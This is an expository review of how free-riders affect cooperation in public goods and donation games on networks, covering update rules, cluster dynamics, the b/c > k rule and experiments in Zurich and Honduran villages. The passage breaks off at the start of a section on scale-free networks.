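# Free-Riders and the Persistence of Cooperation on Networks: Egocentric and Ignorant Free-Riding

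## The games, the networks and the two kinds of free-rider

A free-rider benefits from other people's contributions and contributes nothing, or much less than they do. Someone who lives on a street with a neighbourhood watch and never takes a shift is a free-rider, and so is a microbe that feeds on a nutrient which only its neighbours spend energy to release. Free-riding threatens cooperation because every member of a group has the same temptation, and if everyone free-rides there is nothing left to share. Whether it destroys cooperation is less clear. People and organisms mostly interact with a limited set of neighbours rather than the whole population, and economists, biologists and physicists have spent more than thirty years working out what difference that makes. They also disagree about why free-riders hold back. Some free-riders do so because they gain from it, and others because they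 do not know what harm it does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the problem tends to arise when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member is likely to lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. Such a group may produce nothing, or a few members may produce the good while the rest benefit without contributing. If nobody contributes, there is a free-rider problem but, strictly speaking, no free-riding, because there is no good to benefit from.

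David Hume saw around 1740 that the condition about influence depends on numbers. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. A network falls between Hume's two cases because the population may be large, but each member has only a few neighbours.

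### Two games

The donation game is the simplest model of the conflict between individual and joint interest. Two players each decide whether to incur a cost c so that the other gains a benefit b, with b larger than c. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* sets out the payoffs: two donors get b − c each, two players who refuse get 0, and when only one donates, the donor gets −c and the other player b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player gets 1 more by refusing than by donating, whatever the partner does. Two players who care only about their own payoffs therefore both refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both donated. This makes the donation game a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-person model of this conflict. Modellers use "cooperator" for a player who donates and "defector" for one who refuses.

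The public goods game is the version for groups. In its linear form each of G players either puts one unit into a common pool or keeps it. The pool grows by a factor r, and all G members split the result equally, whether they paid in or not. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, write the payoffs in a group with n contributors as follows:

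- contributor: r × n/G − 1
- free-rider: r × n/G

The quantity r/G is the marginal return, what a contributor gets back from each unit it puts in. Take five players and r = 3. One player contributes one unit, the pool becomes 3, and each member receives 0.6. The contributor has got 0.6 back and lost 0.4, while each of the other four has gained 0.6 for nothing. The group as a whole is 2 units richer. The same sum for every possible number of other contributors looks like this:

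| Other members who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In every row, a player gets 0.4 more by free-riding than by contributing, yet five contributors get 2 each and five free-riders get 0. A contributor with at least one fellow contributor ends up with more than it started with, but with less than any free-rider in the same group.

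The dilemma exists whenever r lies between 1 and G. Contributing then enriches the group, because r is above 1, but leaves the contributor worse off, because the marginal return, r/G, is below 1. Laboratory versions fit this pattern. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, used groups of four and a factor of 1.6, which gives a marginal return of 0.4. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* compares groups of 10 and 100 at the same marginal return of 0.3, which requires raising the factor from 3 to 30. A contributor therefore loses the same amount per unit contributed in both groups, but the other members together gain far more in the larger one.

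Within a single group, the two games are closely related. In the five-player example, a contribution has the same effect as four separate donations, one to each other member, with b = 0.6 and c = 0.1. It is less obvious that the games remain closely related on a network, where each player belongs to several overlapping groups.

It also matters that the game is linear. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) compares the linear game with a threshold game, in which everyone receives a fixed reward if total contributions reach a set level and nothing otherwise. Played once, the linear game has a single equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone), in which nobody contributes. The threshold game has many equilibria with positive contributions, because a player gains by contributing a unit that brings the total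 up to the threshold.

### Putting a game on a network

On a network, each player occupies a node, and a link joins two players who interact. A player's degree, k, is the number of links it has. In a complete graph, which modellers also call a well-mixed population, every player is linked to every other. This is the baseline case, in which defectors in the donation game always earn more than cooperators and drive them out. Other common choices are lattices, where players sit on a grid and interact with their four or eight nearest neighbours, random networks, and scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links.

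A cooperator on a network usually has to help all its neighbours or none. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) analyses a model in which a cooperator with k neighbours, i of them cooperators, earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. With b = 3 and c = 1 as before, and four neighbours each, a cooperator earns 3 − 4 = −1 if one neighbour cooperates and 9 − 4 = 5 if three do. A defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 3. So a cooperator among cooperators can earn more than a defector at the edge of the cluster, although the defector would earn more than any cooperator with the same neighbours. Network reciprocity, the survival of cooperators because they are linked mostly to one another, depends on this difference in neighbours.

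The difference matters only if players respond to it, and their response depends on the update rule, which determines how a player changes strategy. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) describe the main update rules in *Evolutionary game theory*.

Most of the update rules are forms of copying. Under "follow the best", a player adopts the strategy of the neighbour with the highest payoff if that payoff exceeds its own. Under proportional imitation, a player compares itself with one random neighbour and, if the neighbour has a higher payoff, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. The Fermi rule also uses a random neighbour, but the probability of copying is 1/(1 + exp(−β × difference)), so a player sometimes copies a neighbour with a lower payoff. The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs affect this probability, which is 1/2 at β = 0 whatever the payoffs.

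Death-birth updating comes from biology. A random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff, where w measures how much the game matters to survival. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also interprets the rule socially. A random person reconsiders their strategy and copies a neighbour's, with a chance proportional to that neighbour's fitness, and the person's own payoff doesn't affect the choice.

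Under best response, a player chooses the action that would give it the highest payoff against its neighbours' current actions, without looking at what they earn. Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, calls the rule myopic because it uses only current information about the neighbours' strategies.

A small example shows how far apart these rules are. A defector has four neighbours. One is a cooperator who sits among cooperators and earns 5; the other three are defectors who earn 3, 0 and 0. The defector itself earns 3. The chance that it becomes a cooperator at its next update is:

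| Update rule | Chance of switching to cooperation |
|---|---|
| Follow the best | certain |
| Death-birth (w = 0.1) | 32% |
| Fermi (β = 1) | 22% |
| Proportional imitation | 3% |
| Best response | zero |

With one cooperator among four neighbours, pure chance would give 25%, so payoffs add about 7 percentage points to the death-birth figure. Under best response, the defector would earn 3 − 4 = −1 by cooperating, so it keeps defecting, as defectors always do under this rule in the donation game.

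These single steps do not by themselves show where a population ends up, and the choice of rule has misled people about that. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May reported that a lattice greatly helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice often hurts it in the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. Nowak and May had used follow-the-best, while Hauert and Doebeli had used proportional imitation. Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules and found that most of the contrast came from the rules, not from the games as people had naturally assumed. In the snowdrift game, with mutual cooperation worth 1, the lattice raised cooperation for temptation payoffs up to about 1.7 under follow-the-best, but only up to about 1.15 under proportional imitation.

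Under best response, the network hardly mattered. Roca and colleagues tried lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, and the results looked like those of a well-mixed population except in coordination games on lattices. For the prisoner's dilemma, that means full defection. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found more generally that network reciprocity is absent under rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs. Clusters of cooperators with high payoffs help cooperation to spread only if their neighbours take those payoffs into account.

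Contribution can still survive under best response in some games. In the best-shot game, which *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (2010) examines, one contributor in the neighbourhood is enough, so a player contributes if no neighbour does and otherwise free-rides. With three players in a line, it is stable for the middle player to contribute while both ends free-ride, or for both ends to contribute while the middle player free-rides. The snowdrift game on a square lattice is similar. Takesue notes that best responders there settle into a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors, whereas imitation produces large cooperative clusters.

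### Why a free-rider holds back

Most of these models give defectors a strategy but leave out the reasons a person would have for free-riding. Two free-riders who both contribute nothing may differ completely in what they know.

An egocentric free-rider knows the payoffs and defects because defecting benefits them, while an ignorant free-rider does not know a relevant cost. These labels are not established terms; researchers study the first behaviour as selfishness and the second as confusion or incomplete information. *Ignorance is bliss, but for whom?* uses "ignorant" in nearly the opposite sense, since its "ignorant agents" are unconditional cooperators, whom defectors exploit.

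There are at least three things a free-rider may not know, and they work differently.

A player can be wrong about its own cost of contributing. In the five-player game, contributing a unit really costs 0.4, but a player who forgets its own share of the pool believes the cost is 1. If that player would have given up 0.5 to bring the others 2.4, the mistake turns it from a contributor into a free-rider. The mistake can also hurt the free-rider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a union that offers members an insurance discount large enough to make joining worthwhile. Workers who ignore the union's letter or miscalculate the benefit don't join, and are worse off. The opposite error is also possible. A player who wrongly thinks that contributing is in its own interest will contribute, and may start free-riding after learning the truth. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call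 this the "Confused Learners" hypothesis.

Each unit withheld in the example deprives the other four players of 0.6 each, or 2.4 in all. The free-rider withholds a benefit rather than inflicting an injury, and *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) distinguishes free-riders from parasites for related reasons. A purely selfish player would defect even if it knew about the harm, but ignorance matters for a player who gives other people's payoffs some weight. The threshold is low here. Contributing a unit leaves the player 0.4 worse off, which is a sixth of the 2.4 the others gain, so a player who values others' payoffs at more than a sixth of its own would contribute if it knew the figures.

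When the same players meet repeatedly, a contribution may lead others to contribute in later rounds, as *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* points out, and a defection may make them stop. Suppose that all five players contribute and that the other four will stop for good after a single defection. The defector gains 0.4 once and then loses 2 in every round that follows. If the chance of a further round is always above one in six, defecting lowers even a selfish player's expected total payoff. That response is about as harsh as possible, and milder ones would make defection more attractive. Still, repeated play makes full cooperation a possible equilibrium in most of the two-player versions of the linear game that Wang and colleagues study, though universal defection remains one too.

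An egocentric free-rider can still be ignorant of the later loss. Best response seems purely egocentric, since the agent needs to know the payoffs and acts on nothing else. But the rule is myopic, so the agent considers its immediate payoffs and ignores what its neighbours will do next. A selfish player who could see further might well contribute.

Deliberate ignorance, choosing not to learn what one's action costs others, falls between the two kinds. A deliberately ignorant person lacks this information, as an ignorant free-rider does, but could have learned it and may have avoided it to keep the money with a clear conscience. People can also avoid facts about the game itself. The economist Bruttel studied players who could choose not to learn how long their prisoner's dilemma would last.

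Contribution records alone cannot distinguish these people, since they all contributed nothing. Burton-Chellew and Guérin therefore also had their 616 participants play the game with computerised groupmates, where fairness to others gives no reason to contribute. At the end, participants answered one question about how the payoffs work and another about their motives. I think it was right to ask these separately, because a person can be both selfish and confused.

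### Persistence and erosion

Cooperation persists if its share or level stays above zero in the long run, and erodes if it falls towards zero over repeated rounds. "The long run" does not always mean the same thing.

In simulations, persistence means in practice that a mixture of cooperators and defectors lasts far longer than anyone will observe it. A finite population that changes only by copying always ends up all cooperators or all defectors eventually, but Roca and colleagues show that in a well-mixed snowdrift game the wait can grow exponentially with the size of the population. According to Perc and colleagues, a public goods game on a lattice may need ten thousand to a million steps to settle, where each step gives every player on average one chance to pass on its strategy. The lattice must also be large, from 200 to 1,600 players on a side, or cooperators may die out by accident.

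Experiments with people last for a few dozen rounds at most. In Wang and colleagues' linear game, pairs with equal endowments and equal productivity contributed about 70% of what they had, fairly steadily over 20 rounds. Cooperation persisted on the scale of an experiment, but this is weak evidence about what would happen by round 2,000.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) covers public goods games in 134 Honduran villages, where some groups settled into lasting high cooperation and others into lasting low cooperation. Free-riders made up 8.5% of all participants, but 25.9% of those on the low path and practically none of those on the high path. This report classes a lasting low path as persistence at a low level of cooperation, not as erosion. The concentration of free-riders on the low path does not by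 itself show that they caused the low cooperation.

Researchers hold four main positions on what free-riders do to cooperation:

- Free-riders wear cooperation down, because conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more, cut back when they see others paying nothing.
- Network structure lets cooperation survive beside free-riders, because cooperators linked mostly to one another earn enough from each other to hold their ground.
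- Some free-riders help to sustain cooperation, or at least belong to any stable form of it, because in some games players contribute only where their neighbours do not.
- Much free-riding comes from not knowing the payoffs, so that contributions depend heavily on what players understand and learn about the game.

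## The view that free-riders wear cooperation down

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually fall. In *Computational Behavioral Models for Public Goods Games on Social Networks*, Tomassini and Antonioni (2019) write that players typically start by contributing about half of what they have and end at around 10–20%. Supporters of the erosion view explain this as a chain reaction. Some conditional cooperators cut back in response to free-riders, and others then respond to those cuts, so the group can end up with very little even if most players are well-meaning.

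### Matching only part of what others give

The main evidence comes from *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010). Conditional cooperators might cut back because they expect less from others, or because they want to give somewhat less than others do. The experiment separated these reasons by measuring preferences and beliefs in the same people.

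The 140 participants were students in Zurich who played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each group member. Participants had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before they could begin, which makes confusion less likely as an alternative explanation of the decline.

To measure preferences, the experimenters gave each participant a table of the 21 possible average contributions of the other three members, from 0 to 20. The participant wrote down how much they would give in each case. A random draw then picked one member of each group whose table determined their contribution, while the other three gave an amount they had chosen in advance. Any entry could therefore turn out to cost real money. This game took place only once, so participants had no reason to give in the hope of encouraging others later. Their tables fell into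 four types:

- 55% were conditional cooperators.
- 23% were free-riders, who entered zero in every row.
- 12% were "triangle contributors", who gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, and then gave less.
- 10% fitted none of these patterns.

The same people also played ten rounds of the ordinary game, in new random groups each time. In every round they guessed what the others would contribute and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Half of the sessions put the ten rounds before the table. The tables were much the same in either order, so watching contributions fall for ten rounds had apparently not changed how much people were willing to contribute.

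Fischbacher and Gächter then replaced the participants with simulated players. When these players updated their beliefs as the real ones had, but gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When they gave partly according to the real participants' tables, contributions fell, closely following the decline in the laboratory. So people came to expect less because contributions fell, and contributions fell because most people matched others only in part, not simply because people grew more pessimistic over time.

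The estimated equations show how this works:

- belief = 0.415 × others' last average + 0.569 × previous belief + 0.118
- contribution = 0.242 × amount in the person's table + 0.666 × belief − 0.473

A straight line fitted to the tables gives an average entry of 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average. Combining the three, a typical player who expects others to give 10 tokens gives about 7.4. Other players see this and lower their expectations, but only partly, because they also hold on to what they believed before. Expectations therefore fall by about 11% a round. This slows the decline in contributions considerably. When simulated players simply expected the last round to repeat, contributions fell much faster than they actually had.

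It is less clear where the decline ends. Under the equations above, contributions fall almost to zero. If players follow only the average table and expect each round to repeat the last, contributions settle at 1.7 tokens. The difference comes from the small constants in the equations, which can't be estimated precisely from ten rounds of data. Fischbacher and Gächter's claim that after some time "all types behave like income-maximizing free riders" is therefore a little stronger than their evidence.

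They also conclude that free-riders merely speed up the decline. They gave every simulated player the average table and found that contributions fell almost as before, except in the last few rounds. But the average table already includes the free-riders' zeros, so this test spreads free-riding evenly across the players rather than removing it. A rough way to remove it is to take the 23% of zeros out of the average. The remaining players then contribute about 1.24 + 0.55 × others' average, and the resting point rises from 1.7 tokens to 2.8. Contributions would still fall a long way from 8, so the conclusion holds up.

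### How partial matching and free-riding combine

A simpler model makes it easier to compare the two causes. Suppose that a share f of the players always gives nothing, and that everyone else gives m times the last round's average. The average then changes by a factor of (1 − f) × m each round. Starting from 10:

| Free-riders (f) | Matching (m) | Next three rounds | Rounds until the average is below 1 |
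|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10, 10, 10 | never |
| 0 | 0.9 | 9, 8.1, 7.29 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 7.5, 5.63, 4.22 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 6.75, 4.56, 3.08 | 6 |

Either cause alone is enough to wear cooperation down. If a quarter of the players free-ride, the others must give a third more than the last average every round to keep the average steady. Few people in Zurich came close to that, since most of their tables listed contributions below the average they were responding to.

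Conditional cooperators in this model respond to how much others contribute, not to their reasons, so an egocentric free-rider and an ignorant one do the same damage as long as both keep giving nothing. Their effects could still differ if one of them would stop free-riding after learning something new.

### One free-rider on a network

On a network, a free-rider directly affects only its neighbours. Suppose one agent never contributes, and all the others start at 10 and then contribute the average of what their neighbours contributed last round. If the agents sit on a ring, the free-rider's two neighbours drop to 5 in the first round, because each has one neighbour giving 0 and one giving 10. In the second round the agents just beyond them drop to 7.5, and the effect keeps spreading outwards.

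On any finite connected network, contributions tend to zero. An agent gives the average of its neighbours' previous contributions, which were themselves averages of their neighbours' earlier contributions, and so on. After t rounds, the agent's contribution therefore equals 10 times the probability that a t-step random walk from that agent has not hit the free-rider. The walk is certain to hit the free-rider eventually, so this probability tends to zero as t grows.

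How long this takes depends on the network. On a ring of n agents, contributions are multiplied by cos(π/n) each round in the long run. The table gives the number of rounds contributions take to halve, once the early rounds are over, on a ring, a complete graph, and a star, where the only links are between one central agent and each of the others.

| Network | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
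| Star, free-rider in the centre | all zero after one round | all zero after one round |
| Complete graph | 6 | 34 |
| Star, free-rider at the edge | 12 | 67 |
| Ring | 14 | about 350 |

A ring five times as large takes about 25 times as long, because the time a random walk takes to cover a distance grows with the square of that distance. After ten rounds, the other agents' average has fallen from 10 to 5.4 on the ring of 10, but only to 9.1 on the ring of 50. An experimenter who watched the larger ring for ten rounds could easily conclude that cooperation was persisting.

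The network matters much less when agents only partly match their neighbours. If each agent gives 0.9 times its neighbours' average, contributions on the ring of 50 halve every 6.6 rounds without a free-rider and every 6.5 rounds with one. On a large, sparse network, a single free-rider only slightly speeds up the decline that partial matching already causes.

The result also depends on no agent always contributing the full amount. If one agent gives 10 in every round and the others return to exact matching, each of the others settles at 10 times the chance that a random walk from it reaches the full contributor before the free-rider. On a ring, contributions fall linearly from 10 at the contributor to 0 at the free-rider, and the average is 5 wherever the two sit. But on a star, every other agent ends up giving 10 if the contributor is in the centre and the free-rider is at the edge, and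 0 if the two swap places.

With partial matching, one full contributor still keeps the average above zero, but only agents close to it give much. At m = 0.9 on a long ring, the contributor's neighbours settle at about 6.3, agents two steps away at about 3.9, and agents three steps away at about 2.5.

Researchers who study opinions use the same mathematics. Morris DeGroot proposed repeated averaging in 1974 as a model of how a group reaches consensus, and later modellers added "stubborn agents" who never change their minds. A fixed free-rider is a stubborn agent whose opinion is zero. Everyone eventually adopts the opinion of a single stubborn agent, but opinions continue to differ if two stubborn agents disagree.

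Real players stick to their own habits more than these agents do. In *Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Wunder, Suri and Watts fitted several rules to ten-round games on networks of 24 players, who each had five neighbours and could contribute from 0 to 10 points. Some games included computer players that always gave nothing. A rule based only on the neighbours' last average contribution predicted a player's next contribution with an error of 3.16 points on a standard measure. A rule based only on the player's own last contribution had an error of 2.25, and combining the two reduced it to 2.18.

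In the averaging model, this kind of habit slows erosion but does not stop it. If agents give equal weight to their own last contribution and to their neighbours' average, contributions on the ring of 10 halve every 28 rounds instead of every 14. Wunder and colleagues also found that contributions clustered around two levels. Their averaging rules predicted the overall average well but predicted this clustering very badly. The average may therefore fall smoothly even when individual players switch abruptly from giving a lot to giving little.

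### How many free-riders it takes

One free-rider is enough to end contributions if everyone else simply gives the average of what others gave. Simulations with more varied players produce very different results. One of them, with agents modelled on how 72 students in Egypt played, gave 100 agents 10 tokens each and counted cooperation as collapsed once the average contribution fell below one token. Collapse took more than 40% free-riders when the rest of the population was a random mix of types, but only 10% when all the others matched the average exactly. When all the others tended to give more than the average, contributions stayed just above one token even with 70% free-riders.

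The simple model above explains most of this spread. With exact matching and 10% free-riders, the average falls by a tenth every round. Agents who give the last average plus a fixed amount a keep contributing even when the average is near zero, so the average settles at a × (1 − f)/f, which is positive for any share of free-riders f below 100%. The generous agents in the simulation added about 1.9 tokens when contributions were low, which gives an average of 0.8 tokens with 70% free-riders. The simulated free-riders also gave one token about a quarter of the time, which raises the average to roughly 1.1.

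So there is no general critical share of free-riders. The critical share depends on what the other players do when contributions are already low, and experiments seldom last long enough to show that clearly. Even the cooperation that had not collapsed was low, at 1.1 tokens, or 11% of what the agents had.

Contributions can also decline without anyone responding to free-riders. Tomassini and Antonioni simulated 500 agents on a social network with an average of six links each. The agents use only what they gave and what they earned to adjust their contributions. An agent that gets back less than it put in lowers its contribution by a quarter of its endowment. Otherwise, it is equally likely to raise its contribution by the same amount or leave it unchanged.

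With a multiplication factor up to about 1.8, contributions fell smoothly and levelled off at around 10%, much as they do in experiments. They probably stay above zero because an agent that gives nothing can't make a loss, so it keeps trying a small contribution. With a factor above about 2.2, contributions rose until everyone gave everything, even though the average group had seven members and free-riding still paid more.

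A falling average is therefore weak evidence that conditional cooperators are reacting to free-riders, because agents who never look at anyone else can produce the same decline. Fischbacher and Gächter have a stronger case because they separately measured what people wanted to do and what they expected others to do, and the two together predicted the decline.

### Free-riders in Honduran villages

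*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* tests the erosion view on a much larger scale and far from a university. In 2022 and 2023, 2,591 villagers played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player had 12 lempiras a round, and the experimenters doubled the group's contributions. The stakes were high, since a typical day's cash income in the region is about 50 lempiras. Players knew that their groupmates came from their own village, but not who they were or how many rounds there would be.

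Contributions fell slowly, from an average of just over 7 lempiras to about 6. In Zurich, the average had fallen from about 8 tokens to about 2 over the same number of rounds. The number of villagers who gave nothing rose from 165 in the first round to 224 in the last, while the number who gave everything hardly changed. Between those extremes, 472 players went from above the first-round average to below it, and only 195 went the other way.

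One possible reason for the slower decline is that the Honduran groups stayed together, so a player could hope to keep the others contributing. The decline also showed signs of levelling off. Players who gave less than about 5.75 lempiras tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more than that tended to give less. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, but the pattern fits contributions settling near half the endowment better than contributions falling to zero.

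The concentration of free-riders on the low path does not strongly support the erosion view. The researchers used a clustering method to sort individual players, not whole groups, into paths by their ten contributions, and they used the same contributions to decide who counted as a free-rider. A player who hardly ever gives anything will therefore land on the low path almost by definition, whatever effect they have on other people.

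The study also reports that groups with a larger share of free-riders had a larger share of players on the low path, with a coefficient of 0.643. This figure appears to count the free-riders themselves. In the same regression, a group with none of the three named types (free-riders, conditional cooperators and triangle contributors) would have about 29% of its members on the low path. Replacing all of them with free-riders would raise the share by 71 percentage points, to 100%, even if free-riders influenced no one. The coefficient corresponds to an increase of 64 points, with a standard error of about 7, so it gives no sign that free-riders pulled their groupmates down.

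Better evidence on cause comes from how players responded to what their groupmates had given in the previous round. Unfortunately, the estimates differ a great deal:

- The study's preferred method finds that a player gives about 1 lempira more for each extra lempira in the groupmates' average.
- A simpler comparison of each player with themselves across rounds gives 0.75.
- A model that separates the types gives about 0.34 for conditional cooperators and nothing measurable for free-riders.
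- A model that pools all players finds no measurable response.

When a free-rider takes the place of an average contributor, the average contribution that each of the other four sees falls by about 1.6 lempiras. In the next round, each of them would give 1.6 lempiras less on the highest estimate, but only about 0.5 less if they respond like the conditional cooperators in the third model.

The highest estimate has a very small margin of error, but it uses what groupmates gave two rounds ago to isolate the effect of what they gave in the last round. This requires the strong assumption that the earlier contributions don't influence the player in any other way. In a fixed group, people may well remember the earlier round, and the groupmates' earlier contributions may also have been a response to the player's own.

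The design would allow a cleaner test, because the experimenters assigned villagers to groups at random. Some groups got a free-rider by chance and others did not, so researchers could compare how the other members behaved in the two kinds of group. They would need to identify free-riders before the group starts playing, for example with a table like the one in Zurich. Otherwise, some of the people they count as free-riders may be conditional cooperators who stopped contributing because others in their group gave little.

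## The view that network structure lets cooperation survive beside free-riders

In the averaging models, a free-rider lowers its neighbours' contributions and carries on as before. Those models leave out the effect on the free-rider's own earnings. A successful free-rider soon has mostly other free-riders as neighbours, and because they contribute nothing, it earns very little. If strategies spread according to what players earn, this loss can let cooperation survive. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, conclude from earlier studies that structured populations can maintain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under suitable circumstances. Much of the theory since 1992 concerns what those circumstances are.

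### How a cluster holds its border

Nowak and May put their players on a square grid, where each plays with its eight nearest neighbours. Some players always cooperate and others always defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T > 1 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. After each round, everyone updates at the same time by follow-the-best.

A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears after one round. Clusters last much longer, and Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, explains this by comparing payoffs at their edges. On a long straight border between cooperators and defectors, the payoffs are:

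- 5 for a cooperator on the border, who has two cooperators beside it and three behind it
- 8 for a cooperator one row further back
- 3T for a defector on the border, who touches three cooperators
- 0 for a defector one row further back

A cooperator on the border sees a defector earning 3T, but it also sees a cooperator behind it earning 8, so it keeps cooperating as long as T is below 8/3. A defector on the border compares its own 3T with the 5 earned by the cooperator across from it and switches if T is below 5/3. At T = 1.6, the defector earns 4.8, which is less than 5, so it switches. All the defectors along the border do the same, and the cluster of cooperators grows by a row.

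Defectors do better at corners. A defector at the corner of a square block touches five cooperators and earns 5T. The cooperator diagonally across from it compares this with the 8 that a cooperator further back earns, and it defects if T is above 8/5. Large clusters therefore behave as follows:

| T | Straight border | Corner of a block of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.6 | cooperators advance | defectors cannot advance |
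| 1.6 to 1.667 | cooperators advance | defectors advance |
| 1.667 to 2 | neither side moves | defectors advance |

In the narrow middle band, clusters of both kinds grow, collide and break up, and from most starting positions the share of cooperators settles near 30%. Above that band, the outcome depends on the starting position, but cooperators can still survive. A block of nine cooperators surrounded by defectors stays unchanged until T reaches 8/3, because its corner players can see the cooperator in the middle earning 8.

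In *Necessity and Chance*, May describes a version in which each player also plays against itself, which makes sense if a "player" is a group that holds a territory. Self-play adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff, moves the middle band to between 1.8 and 2, and gives about 32% cooperators. Nowak and May also tried placing players irregularly, letting chance affect who wins a site, and updating one player at a time. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of T.

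These payoffs favor cooperators more than the donation game does, because a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing. In the donation game, a border cooperator earns 5b − 8c and a border defector earns 3b, so the cluster advances only if b/c is above 4. EvoLudo, an online collection of evolutionary simulations, gives an equivalent condition as a rough limit for the survival of clusters under follow-the-best, and adds that noise tends to narrow the range in which they survive.

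### The b/c rule

Payoffs are decisive under follow-the-best, where a difference of 0.2 is enough to move a whole border. Ohtsuki and colleagues instead assumed weak selection, under which the game only slightly influences which strategies spread. They found that selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours each player has.

Their argument uses death-birth updating and compares a cooperator and a defector competing for the same empty site. Which of them is likely to earn more depends on how many cooperating neighbours each has.

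Under weak selection, strategies spread almost at random. Even random copying creates clusters, because a new player always has at least one neighbour of its own type, the one it copied. Ohtsuki and colleagues measure this clustering by tracking the links between cooperators. Let p be the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q the chance that a given neighbour of a defector cooperates.

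- When a cooperator replaces a defector, the network gains 1 + (k − 1)q such links on average. The 1 is the link to the neighbour it copied.
- When a defector replaces a cooperator, the network loses (k − 1)p such links on average. The neighbour that the new player copied is a defector, so only the other k − 1 neighbours count.

Under random copying, both replacements happen equally often, so clustering stops changing when the gain equals the loss, or (k − 1)p − (k − 1)q = 1. A cooperator then has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector, not counting the empty site.

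The cooperator earns b(k − 1)p − ck and the defector earns b(k − 1)q, leaving out what each received from the player who died, which is the same for both and cancels out. The difference is b − ck, because the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbor than the defector but bears a cost of c for helping each of its k neighbors. The cooperator therefore earns more when b/c is greater than k.

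"Favours" has a precise meaning here. If the game had no effect, a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors would have a 1/N chance that its strategy eventually takes over the whole population. Selection favours cooperation if the chance is higher than that. With k = 4, c = 1, 100 players and w = 0.01, solving the equations gives approximately:

| b/c | Cooperator's advantage, b − ck | Chance that one cooperator takes over | Chance that one defector takes over |
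|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

So the rule predicts that selection opposes cooperation at b/c = 3 and favours it at b/c = 5. But even at 5, a lone cooperator fails to take over more than 98% of the time. The rule also describes takeovers rather than coexistence, because this population always ends up with only one strategy. If players very occasionally switched strategy at random, the missing strategy would return, and the population would be almost all cooperators about 73% of the time at b/c = 5 and about 27% of the time at b/c = 3. When selection is this weak, cooperation is more common than defection above the threshold, but it can persist on either side.

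The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than k, that everyone has the same number of neighbours, and that the network has no loops, so that a player's neighbours are not also neighbours of one another. Real social networks routinely violate the last two assumptions. In simulations with 100 and 500 players, the rule b/c > k worked well on rings, lattices and random networks, and slightly less well on scale-free ones. The condition was necessary but not quite sufficient, especially on irregular networks with an average of ten neighbours. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) accounts for links of unequal strength by replacing k with an "effective degree". This could help the case for persistence, because someone with many acquaintances but only a few strong ties may have a low effective degree. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation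 on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) derives corresponding conditions for group games.

The update rule matters more than any of this. If a player can also keep its own strategy, with a probability that depends on its own payoff, the threshold rises to k + 2, so b/c = 5 is no longer enough with four neighbours. Under birth-death updating, where a successful player reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection does not favour cooperation, however large b/c is. In that case, a cooperator competes with a defector next to it. The cooperator still has one more cooperating neighbour among the rest, but the defector has the cooperator itself, so both receive the same benefits and only the cooperator loses c.

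Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested testing the rule by having people play on networks with different numbers of links, and experimenters have since done so. Under the rule, cooperation should do better when people have fewer neighbours. Research on scale-free networks, which began at about the same time, found however that cooperation can do very well when a few players have many neighbours.

### Why defecting hubs undo themselves

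Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that scale-free networks greatly promote cooperation. In their model, a player's payoff is the total it earns from all its neighbours, so a hub can earn far more than anyone near it, and its neighbours tend to copy it.

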